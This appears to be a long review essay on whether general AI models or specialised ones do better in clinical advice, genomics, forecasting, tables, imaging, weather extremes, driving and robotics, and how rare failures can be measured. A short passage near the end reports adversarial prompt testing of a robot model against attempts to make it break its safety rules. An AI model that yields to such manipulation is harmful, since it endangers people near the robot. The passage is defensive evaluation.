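The NOHARM benchmark measures harm instead of preference. It uses 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A system makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a needed one. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agreed on that rating.

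Palmer (2026), in the STAT News article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 per cent for general models. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, and the automatic grader was strict about actions that an answer implied but did not state. When the researchers explicitly asked for complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools as a group still did better than the four best general models.

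This is the best evidence so far that specialised tools have an advantage. The cases are based on real ones, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance, and the advantage does not depend on one company's users. But the evidence is limited to detailed specialist consultations. The four specialised tools also work by searching medical literature, so their advantage is not evidence that further medical pretraining would help. The general models in the NYU and Feng studies could search the web too, so those studies compared two ways of combining a language model with retrieval.

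The newest results are mixed. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a clinical system called Doctorina on 150 invented consultations in Polish. Doctorina came first in diagnosis, ahead of the general model Kimi K3, but Claude Opus 5 narrowly led in managing patient care.

### Conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence was directly involved in the study that it won. Palmer reports that the company approached Feng's group about a new comparison three days after the NYU paper appeared. It helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. The researchers, none of whom works for OpenEvidence, settled the statistical analysis beforehand, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. These measures protect the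 analysis well, but they cannot correct for drawing the questions from people who already use the product, a limitation that Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

OpenEvidence also alleged that the NYU study had "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked Nature Medicine for a retraction and a public apology. It said the NYU team had asked for API access to build a competing clinical product, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required. The team had submitted the paper in December 2025, six months before publication, but that date does not show what interests its members had. A hospital with its own clinical model might want OpenEvidence to look weak, though it would have less reason to make Google's and Anthropic's general models look strong.

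OpenEvidence has been inconsistent in its objections to public tests. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said in July that it would give researchers access only if they used no multiple-choice benchmarks. In September the company announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100 per cent on MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The company also released three other models for clinicians at the same time, so both June studies describe older versions of the product.

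### What would settle the matter

Neither June study followed any patients. Better answers may not lead to better care, because a doctor still has to notice and use them. Wu and colleagues tested this by randomising 101 doctors, who wrote treatment plans for six cases each under three conditions: no AI, GPT-5.4, or any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors often left out good suggestions, and even with help they scored below many AI systems working alone. Real references may also fail to support the advice that cites them. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's references and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not check whether they supported its advice.

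A decisive trial would randomly assign whole clinics, because doctors in the same clinic share advice and patients. It would need four groups:

1. Doctors with their usual references and no AI.
2. Doctors with a general model that can search the web.
3. Doctors with the same general model, plus a curated medical library and clinical instructions.
4. Doctors with a commercial clinical tool.

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would isolate the effect of specialisation, much as Jeong and Garg did when they tested medical models against their base models. Group 4 would show whether a commercial product does better than this simple adaptation, and group 1 would show whether any of the systems helps at all.

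An independent panel would count deaths, unplanned hospital admissions and serious medication errors over a fixed period, without knowing which group each patient was in. It would include every patient of each clinic, because doctors may ask different tools about different patients, and counting only the patients they asked about would make the groups impossible to compare. An outside funder would have to pay, and the companies would supply access to the software but would not control the questions, recruitment or analysis.

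Such a trial would be large. If 2 per cent of patients suffered a serious event with one tool and 1.8 per cent with another, researchers would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need even more because patients of the same clinic tend to resemble each other. Jonathan Chen, one of the NOHARM researchers, told Palmer that "the technology moves faster than RCTs [randomised controlled trials] can finish". One answer is to let every group receive updates as they come out. The trial would then compare general and specialised products as doctors use them over a year or two, instead of versions that their makers have already replaced.

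Oermann and Nadler favour quicker observational studies. Oermann suggests tracking the patients of doctors with and without access to language models, and Nadler suggests comparing health systems that adopted different tools by chance. Both kinds of study could use existing records on readmissions and deaths. But hospitals rarely choose software by chance, and a hospital that pays for a clinical tool may also have more staff or healthier patients.

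## Genomes, forecasts, images and other specialist data

Medical questions, company reports and programming problems are all text, which general models are trained on in enormous quantities. DNA sequences, sales records and measurements from living cells are harder to obtain, because the web holds millions of articles about genes but far less raw laboratory data, and most companies keep their sales records private. On such data, small models trained for one task have often matched or beaten large pretrained ones, although pretrained models have become more competitive since 2024.

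### Why broad training may not help

A model can transfer only what its training data contain. A model trained on text about gene regulation, but on few DNA sequences paired with measurements, may explain the subject well but predict such measurements badly.

Numerical data pose a separate problem because a language model reads numbers as tokens, and 999 and 1,000 share no characters even though their values are nearly the same. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a general model with extra scientific training. Its developers found that converting a long signal into text or a picture loses information, so they added a component that reads the numbers directly. The model beat four general models without such a component on nine tasks involving scientific signals. On one task, its F1 score was 88.3, compared with 17.9 for the best of the other models. Those models were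 cheaper or older, so the component may not account for the whole difference.

Specialist data can also have a structure that text lacks. Swapping the age and weight columns in a table of patients changes the text given to a language model but not the information about the patients. In DNA, a short pattern often has the same function in many places, which suits a convolutional network. A developer who knows such facts can build them into a small network, which then does not have to learn them from billions of examples. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that these built-in assumptions help only when they fit the problem.

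In these fields, "general" often describes a model that handles many tasks within one data type. The Nucleotide Transformer, pretrained on the genomes of many species, can take on a wide range of DNA tasks but cannot read English. GPT-6 Astra is general across many data types, so a result in which a small network beats the Nucleotide Transformer does not show that the network would beat GPT-6 Astra.

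### Small networks in 2024

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on more than fifty tasks in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. "Foundation model" is a common name for a large pretrained model, here one that is general within a single data type. They had noticed that developers often compared these models only with each other.

The models for DNA and satellite images started as standard convolutional networks. An automatic search chose how many neighbouring positions each layer takes as input and how far apart those positions are. A second search chose the training settings. All the training data came from the task itself.

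For forecasting they used linear autoregression, which is about a century old. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous p values:

y_t = c + w₁y_(t−1) + w₂y_(t−2) + … + w_p y_(t−p)

Standard software rarely uses a p above five. Xu and colleagues allowed values up to 512, so their model has at most 513 adjustable numbers.

| Field | Tasks | Tuned model without pretraining | Best pretrained model | Better score |
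|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 18 | 0.761 | 0.725 | Higher |
| Satellite images | 9 | 77.85 | 78.80 | Higher |
| Forecasting | 28 | 0.551 | 0.538 | Lower |

The small models won clearly only in genomics, and much of their lead there came from one group of tasks, which concern chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around. Over all 18 tasks, the tuned network's average rank was 3.69, barely ahead of a version of the Nucleotide Transformer at 3.81. In forecasting, the tuned autoregression beat most of the pretrained models, and its error was about 2 per cent higher than that of the best one.

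Tuning made a large difference. An ordinary convolutional network scored 0.694 in genomics, below several pretrained models, so a researcher who stopped before tuning it would have concluded that pretraining was worthwhile. The results reflect the field as of 2024, and none of the pretrained models was a general model that can also write code or answer medical questions.

### What happens when someone switches a gene off

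Simple methods have done best in predicting the results of perturbation experiments in cell biology. These experiments switch a gene off or turn it up and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Researchers want predictions because nobody can test every pair of the roughly 20,000 human genes. Several groups have pretrained models on measurements from millions of single cells, partly for this purpose.

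Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these models and two other deep networks. One experiment had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. Their baseline adds the two separate effects:

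prediction for A and B together = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A is the activity of every gene, on a logarithmic scale, when only A is turned up, and y_0 is the activity in untreated cells. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet every model had a substantially larger error.

The formula cannot, by construction, predict an interaction, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. None of the seven learned models found interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells, even though this is where a learned model should be most useful.

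The researchers also tested predictions for genes that were not perturbed in the training data. No deep network consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results. The method that consistently won was a linear model pretrained on perturbation experiments in other cells. Pretraining on measurements of millions of unperturbed cells helped very little, probably because those measurements don't show how cells respond to perturbation.

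This benchmark covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which the developers of one model had deliberately left out of its training data. Another comparison, *Systema*, covers ten datasets and finds that simple averages perform about as well as three established methods. In November 2026, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* and *How Far Can Linear Go?* still started from the premise that pretrained single-cell models do not reliably beat simple baselines.

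There are some signs of change. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents a purpose-built network that beats the additive formula, though only narrowly (0.449 to 0.442 on one measure). A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, points to newer measures on which pretrained models do better and concludes that "the jury is still out".

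### Short and long histories

Pretrained forecasting models have improved since 2024, but they are hard to test fairly. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites an analysis of 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate such models. Only about 6 per cent of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known formulas. They used the series to compare TimesFM-3 with classical methods such as automatic ARIMA, which predicts from past values and errors and selects its own settings. Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026 after pretraining it on more than a trillion data points.

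Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods were consistently more accurate. In 12-step forecasts, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's for every combination of formula and series length, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one combination. The classical methods failed worst with only 24 monthly values, which include each month just twice, so automatic ARIMA stopped modelling the seasons. With four or more yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal data whose formula matched its assumptions.

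The same pattern appeared in 1,000 real monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition. The researchers hid part of each series' history and measured the error relative to a baseline that repeated the value from a year earlier.

| History available | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Average of three classical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 months | 1.046 | 1.175 | 1.096 |
| Last 48 months | 0.961 | 1.019 | 0.955 |
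| Last 96 months | 0.942 | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| All (typically 281 months) | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

Pretraining makes up for missing history when a series is short. When the history is long enough, averaging three old methods does as well as TimesFM-3, and the four best entries in the 2018 M4 competition do better. TimesFM-3 may also have seen some M4 data, although Google's documented collection of real series was designed to exclude them. On 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after its documented training data ends, its average error was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for automatic ARIMA. The difference was not statistically reliable, and it came partly from a few series, such as short-term interest rates, in which TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement much too far.

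Results for one pretrained model do not necessarily apply to others. Of the five models, only TimesFM-3 avoided large failures in the simulation, and it lost that advantage when forecasts extended beyond about two years. For products that sell only occasionally, its central forecast was no better than predicting zero sales.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids contamination by collecting each forecast before the outcome exists. Its 17 data streams range from river levels to bicycle hire. Pretrained models forecast them well without further training, but the ranking of models differed sharply from the rankings on fixed benchmarks. A buyer who picks the top model in a published benchmark table may therefore not get the best one for future data.

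### Tables

Pretraining has brought its clearest gains on tables, the form in which banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their data. The usual tool has long been boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A pretrained model such as TabPFN instead takes the labelled rows and the new rows together as input, and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. TabPFN's developers got around the shortage of public tables by training its first versions on artificial ones, which a computer can generate in any quantity.

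*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes the main benchmark, TabArena, which has 51 datasets and gives every method the same rows for training and testing. The developers of TabPFN report in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that an enhanced version of their model beat AutoGluon, a combination of many models tuned for four hours, while taking less than a tenth of the time. AutoGluon contains an older TabPFN, so even the strongest conventional rival now relies partly on pretraining.

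*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) gives more recent standings on 13 of these datasets, those in which the task is to predict a number rather than a category. The standings are Elo ratings, which chess players also use. EXAONE-Tabular has 1885, TabPFN-3 has 1800 and AutoGluon has 1776, and the report places Xiaomi's own model above all three. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

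TabPFN-3 leads AutoGluon by 24 rating points, so it should win on about 53 per cent of such tables. EXAONE-Tabular leads by 109 points, so it should win on about 65 per cent, but its rating is uncertain by more than 100 points in either direction.

Older methods can still win on individual tables despite ratings like these. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) scores models by how often they rank a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. On a breast cancer table, a standard TabPFN scored 0.885 and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, scored 0.830. On the VulNoneVul table, CatBoost scored 0.693 and TabPFN scored 0.554.

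TabArena's datasets have at most 100,000 rows, and the test rows come from the same population as the training rows. Its results may not apply to a bank with millions of customers whose behaviour changes every year. The winning models are also general only across tabular datasets, so their success is not evidence that a chatbot could replace boosted trees.

### Chess and protein structure

Purpose-built systems had their best-known successes on problems with plenty of exact data and a known structure. A chess program can produce its own training games, as AlphaZero did in Go. Modern chess engines such as Stockfish combine a fast search of possible moves with a small neural network that evaluates positions, and they play far better than any human.

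Biologists had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment and depositing them in a public archive, from which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned. Its design used the fact that two positions in a protein that tend to change together across related species are often close to each other in the folded molecule. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

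These successes do not show that general models are behind today. Early chatbots often made illegal chess moves, but general models have since proved open conjectures, so those early results are a poor guide to current ability. A general model can also run Stockfish or AlphaFold as a tool. The specialised program then does the calculation, while the general model decides when to use it and what to do with the answer.

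### Photographs of eyes and buildings

Images are a favourable case for broad training, because the web is full of photographs. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues at a Zurich hospital compared RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, with smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned all the models on the same four tasks.

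| Task | RETFound, accuracy (%) | Best network pretrained on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categories of retinal scan | 97.29 | 97.96 |
| Diabetic macular edema (swelling) | 99.06 | 99.24 |
| Glaucoma | 92.57 | 93.19 |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 71.15 | 69.61 |

The networks pretrained on photographs matched or beat RETFound on three of the four tasks with about a tenth of its parameters. The differences are small, and for edema they amount to at most four images in a collection of 2,264. For glaucoma, RETFound was slightly ahead on two measures other than accuracy. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because they are the highest each model reached on validation data during training. Pretraining of either kind made a much larger difference, improving accuracy over training from scratch by 5 to 18 percentage points on average, with the largest gain on diabetic retinopathy.

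General models can also do visual work without fine-tuning. In *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes*, Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa (2026) tested ten general models and four specialised ones on photographs of buildings. The models had to identify features that affect flood and hurricane damage, such as the number of floors and the roof material. In 15 of 22 comparisons, the best general model clearly outperformed the specialised one. The exceptions were walls in Britain, some floor counts, and a roof test limited to the three shapes that one specialised model was built to recognise.

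Specialised models did particularly badly in conditions unlike those they were trained in. RoofNet, which identifies roof materials from above, scored 48 out of 100 in a group of cities around the world but 15 in Florida, where always answering "asphalt shingle" would have scored 21. Even a model trained on American street photographs did poorly in Florida, so the source of the images and the labels may matter as much as the region.

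The 22 comparisons overlap, and each compared a specialised model with the best of ten general models on the same photographs, which gives the general models some advantage from luck. The researchers did not retrain the specialised models on local examples, as a city with its own records might. The result applies most strongly to someone choosing between finished products. Neither side clearly won at counting windows, doors and balconies. SAM 3, a specialised tool that outlines objects named in a prompt, miscounted doors by an average of 0.61 per façade, compared with 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.56 for Qwen, a small general model. SAM 3's leads over Claude on windows and balconies were too small to be reliable.

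### Language models for science

Intern-S1-Pro's developers compared it with Biology-Instruction, a smaller language model specialised in DNA, RNA and proteins. The comparison is rare because both language models had trained on the same biological facts, though the Intern team had rewritten them in more fluent language. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 against Biology-Instruction's 39.24 and scored higher on 17 of 21 tasks.

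Two protein tasks account for nearly half of the difference between the models' average scores. On one, about how brightly a protein glows, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and Biology-Instruction scored 2.57. Biology-Instruction was still much better at sorting RNA into families, scoring 63.09 to Intern-S1-Pro's 34.50. Intern-S1-Pro's overall lead could be due to its size (a trillion parameters), its broad training or the rewritten data.

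General models without this biological training did far worse on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, both well below even Biology-Instruction. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but the gap shows how much access to the data mattered. The tasks covered protein function and stability but not structure, so the results are not relevant to AlphaFold. The Intern team also had to keep scientific and ordinary text from interfering with each other during training, so they put different instructions in front of each.

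Science-specialised models did worse than general ones on a test of interpreting laboratory evidence. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 general models and four science-specialised ones on 1,116 questions about results such as spectra, gels and microscope images. Each answer had to follow from the evidence provided. The general models averaged 37.3 per cent and the specialised ones 25.0 per cent. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent, and the best specialised model scored 29.0 per cent.

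All four specialised models belong to the Intern family, so the test mostly compared one developer's models with those of other developers, including the most expensive commercial systems. It did not compare each specialised model with its own base model. But one of the four, Intern-S1-Pro, had a large lead over GPT-5.2 on biological sequences, and that lead evidently did not carry over to reading experimental results.

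### Which data favour which side

The most useful predictor of whether pretraining will help with a task is whether the pretraining data contain the information the task requires. Everyday photographs contain edges, colours and textures that also matter in retinal images, but data from undisturbed cells, however plentiful, contain little information about what a disturbance will do. The number of pretraining examples is therefore a poor predictor by itself.

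Pretraining is more useful when task data are scarce, as the forecasts from 24 months of history illustrate, but only if it is relevant to the task. When Xu and colleagues cut the training data for each task to a fifth, only one pretrained model beat the small models in satellite imaging, one in forecasting and two in genomics. A developer with few examples therefore cannot assume that a large model will make up for the shortage.

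Specialist systems have an advantage when task data are plentiful, especially if someone already knows the structure of the problem. Automatic ARIMA did best on long series that followed its own formula, and the additive rule for genes worked because most pairs of genes hardly interact. Private data give an advantage to their owner, which may be a specialist firm, but the owner can also use the data to adapt a general model, as the comparison with Biology-Instruction illustrates.

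In a new setting, a general model has the advantage over a specialist if only the general model's training data covered that setting. This is common with photographs but much less common with data from a laboratory's own instruments. A city surveying its roofs would therefore do well to try a general model first, while a laboratory with thousands of its own perturbation experiments should start with a linear model. These expectations come from a handful of fields and could fail in others, but a linear model is easy to run.

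## Rare failures in weather forecasting, driving and robotics

Weather researchers can compare millions of forecasts with what happened, so they can look for rare, serious errors that don't show up in an average score. Few forecasts concern record heat or wind, but these matter most for public warnings.

### Forecasting records

Weather services have long relied on physics-based models, which start from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The best known is HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Learned models such as GraphCast predict the weather using patterns found in past records instead of solving these equations.

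*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The study divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, it took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, the training period for nearly all the learned models. The GraphCast version tested on 2020 was also trained on 2018 and 2019. Any value beyond one of these limits counted as a record.

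In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Two readings a day gave about 179 million temperature values for the year, so roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record.

Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three learned models forecast wind better at nearly all of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same for 2018.

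The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The three models also tended to fail on the same events, so using all of them protects a forecaster less than using three models with independent errors would.

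These results compare learned models with a physical one, not broad models with narrow ones, since all four systems only forecast weather. HRES differs from the other three because its developers built in physical laws, which still apply when temperatures exceed any on record.

### Misses and false alarms

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred creates a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a record every day will score well, because false alarms on other days aren't counted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and added tests that count false alarms, and HRES also did best on those. But a later paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of score.

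They tested HRES and three learned models, including Microsoft's newer Aurora model, on data from 2022. The models' error rates imply the following numbers for every 100 records that occurred.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47 | 99 | 49 | 43 | 62 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 | 70 | 18 | 91 | 19 |
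| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 | 94 | 4 | 96 | 14 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 | 65 | 10 | 90 | 6 |

HRES catches more records than Aurora but raises many more false alarms. Out of 100 heat records, it catches 26 more, with 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better choice if missing a heat record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the threshold is about two times. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply would probably prefer HRES, while a power company that shuts down lines after every wind warning might prefer Aurora.

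One of the scores that Biegert and colleagues used can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and HRES did worst on this score at longer lead times. Most warning services would want the opposite weighting.

Users can also correct for a learned model's tendency to predict extremes too rarely. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted one. A weather service could therefore issue a warning whenever GraphCast predicts a temperature slightly below the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted every model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, and found GraphCast and Fuxi the most informative in most settings. But the adjustment was fitted to the same data used to test the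 models, so a real service might not do as well on future records.

### Learned models that give probabilities

Much of this caution comes from how developers train models that give a single forecast. Training usually minimises the squared error, which pulls the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees, the best single forecast by this measure is 37. If the record is 39, the model will not predict a new one, even though there is a 50 per cent chance of it.

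Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen forecasts that indicates how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat in 2022 from two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen.

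A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, so an easily fixed bias caused much of the gap. The learned models still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimate of the atmosphere had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models did clearly better when Wessel and colleagues used the operational estimate, but most of that lead disappeared with ERA5. The learned models again did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but still missed about half of the records, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

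*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. The learned models were ahead on heat and cold at almost every lead time, but results on wind were mixed. In two-day forecasts, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records came from cases where no record occurred, because it gave less probability to false alarms. Reducing false alarms is useful, but it is different from predicting the records that do occur.

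Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, defined as more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The learned models have now forecast heat well enough to show that they do not always fail in unprecedented weather. There is too little evidence to choose between the two kinds of model for wind or the most extreme heat.

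### What ECMWF runs

ECMWF has run an ensemble version of its own learned model, AIFS, beside its physics-based system since 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures, though at a lower resolution. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded both systems on the same day and stopped running the outside models it had been trying out, including GraphCast and Aurora. The new version of AIFS produces 51 global 15-day forecasts four times a day, according to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*.

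AIFS still depends on the physics-based system because every forecast starts from an "analysis", an estimate of the current atmosphere that combines observations with a short physics-based forecast. In *Research update*, McNally (2026) calls this analysis critical for training and starting the learned models, and describes standalone learned systems as "not yet operationally proven". ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an attempt to remove this dependence with a learned system that forecasts directly from observations. The centre is now bringing that system into real time.

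Zhang's university, KIT, recommends using both physics-based and AI models for high-risk purposes (*Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events*, 2026). The results on newer ensembles weaken the original reason for this advice, but using two systems that fail in different ways is still safer than using one.

### How many clean trials are enough

Few organisations have as many test cases as a weather service, and a system may pass every test it gets. Suppose that it fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

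(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total. A perfect score on 1,000 medical exam questions is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, even if patients' questions resemble the exam.

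Trials are often not independent. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells, so the 162,751 heat records of 2020 represent far fewer separate tests. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) gives a similar reason for testing ECMWF's new six-week forecasting model on more than one year. Much of the skill at that range comes from events that happen only a few times a year, such as sudden warmings of the stratosphere. ECMWF therefore kept the five years from 2007 to 2011 out of the training data.

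Testing driverless cars requires far more trials. In the United States, about 1.2 people died in traffic for every 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. If each mile counts as a trial, a driverless fleet would have to cover 250 million miles (3 / 0.000000012) without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average driver. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take five years to cover that distance.

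Even a much safer fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. Researchers therefore also count injuries and minor crashes, which happen often enough to compare sooner. This assumes that a system that avoids minor crashes also avoids deadly ones, which may be false if the two have different causes.

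### New inputs and new versions

The 3/n bound applies only to the version that the testers used and to inputs like theirs. Suppose that a fraction q of future cases are of a kind that never came up in testing. Nothing is known about the failure rate on those, so it could be as high as 1, and the bound on the overall rate becomes

(1 − q) × 3/n + q.

If 30,000 trials produce no failures and no cases are new (q = 0), the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If 1 per cent of cases are new, the bound rises to about 1 in 100. The real failure rate is probably much lower, but the trials are no longer enough to show that.

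Deliberate attacks are an extreme case of changed inputs. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that, in a test with several hundred prompts, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts to trick a robot into breaking its safety rules. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can use it every time, so the average rate is a poor measure of the risk.

An update can change the failure rate on every kind of input, including those the old version handled well, so strictly speaking, the count of trials without a failure restarts from zero. Weather services can easily test a new model by running it on past dates that were not in its training data and comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed. Replaying recorded drives is less informative for a car, because if the new version brakes earlier, other drivers would have reacted differently. Developers have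 to simulate these reactions, and the simulation may be wrong.

General models that accept free text are more exposed to unfamiliar inputs, because users can ask for things that no tester thought of. A supplier may also update a general model to benefit millions of other customers, and a hospital may not learn that the update made the model worse at its task. A hospital can avoid much of this by limiting the inputs and staying on one model version. Specialized models also need updates, and they can do very badly on unfamiliar inputs, as the roof classifier did in Florida. The range of permitted inputs and the control over updates therefore matter more than whether the model's training was broad.

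### Inside a driverless car

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines broad training with narrow use. In December 2025 it described a system that includes a fast network, which merges data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, and a vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned from text. Waymo trained this model using Google's general model Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. The vision-language model is meant for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, for which driving records contain few examples.

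Another network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 1.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so there is no time for a large model to write out its reasoning. Waymo therefore distils its large models into smaller ones that run on the car's computer. It also limits where the cars may drive, which reduces the share of situations that are new to them.

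Waymo's published safety data cover 127 million miles travelled without a human driver, up to September 2025. Over that distance, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than the company estimates human drivers would have had.

Waymo's researchers base this estimate on police-reported crashes in the cities where the company operates. They keep only crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles on similar roads, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it. This method is much fairer than comparing Waymo with the national average, which includes motorways and country roads. But the company makes the comparison itself, and it cannot account for every difference between Waymo's driving and human driving, such as the weather or the age of the car.

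These miles are too few to compare deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about 1.5 deaths over the same distance at the national rate. Waymo has also changed its software and expanded its service since then, so the figures apply to an earlier version. They cover the whole car, including its sensors, maps and safety checks, and do not show how much the Gemini-based part contributes.

Crash statistics can also miss dangerous driving. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such cases that school year. Such an error could kill a child, but none of these injured one, so they did not affect the injury figures.

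### Two robot results

Robots have far shorter safety records than cars. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That month Google DeepMind reported a 96 per cent success rate for a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany.

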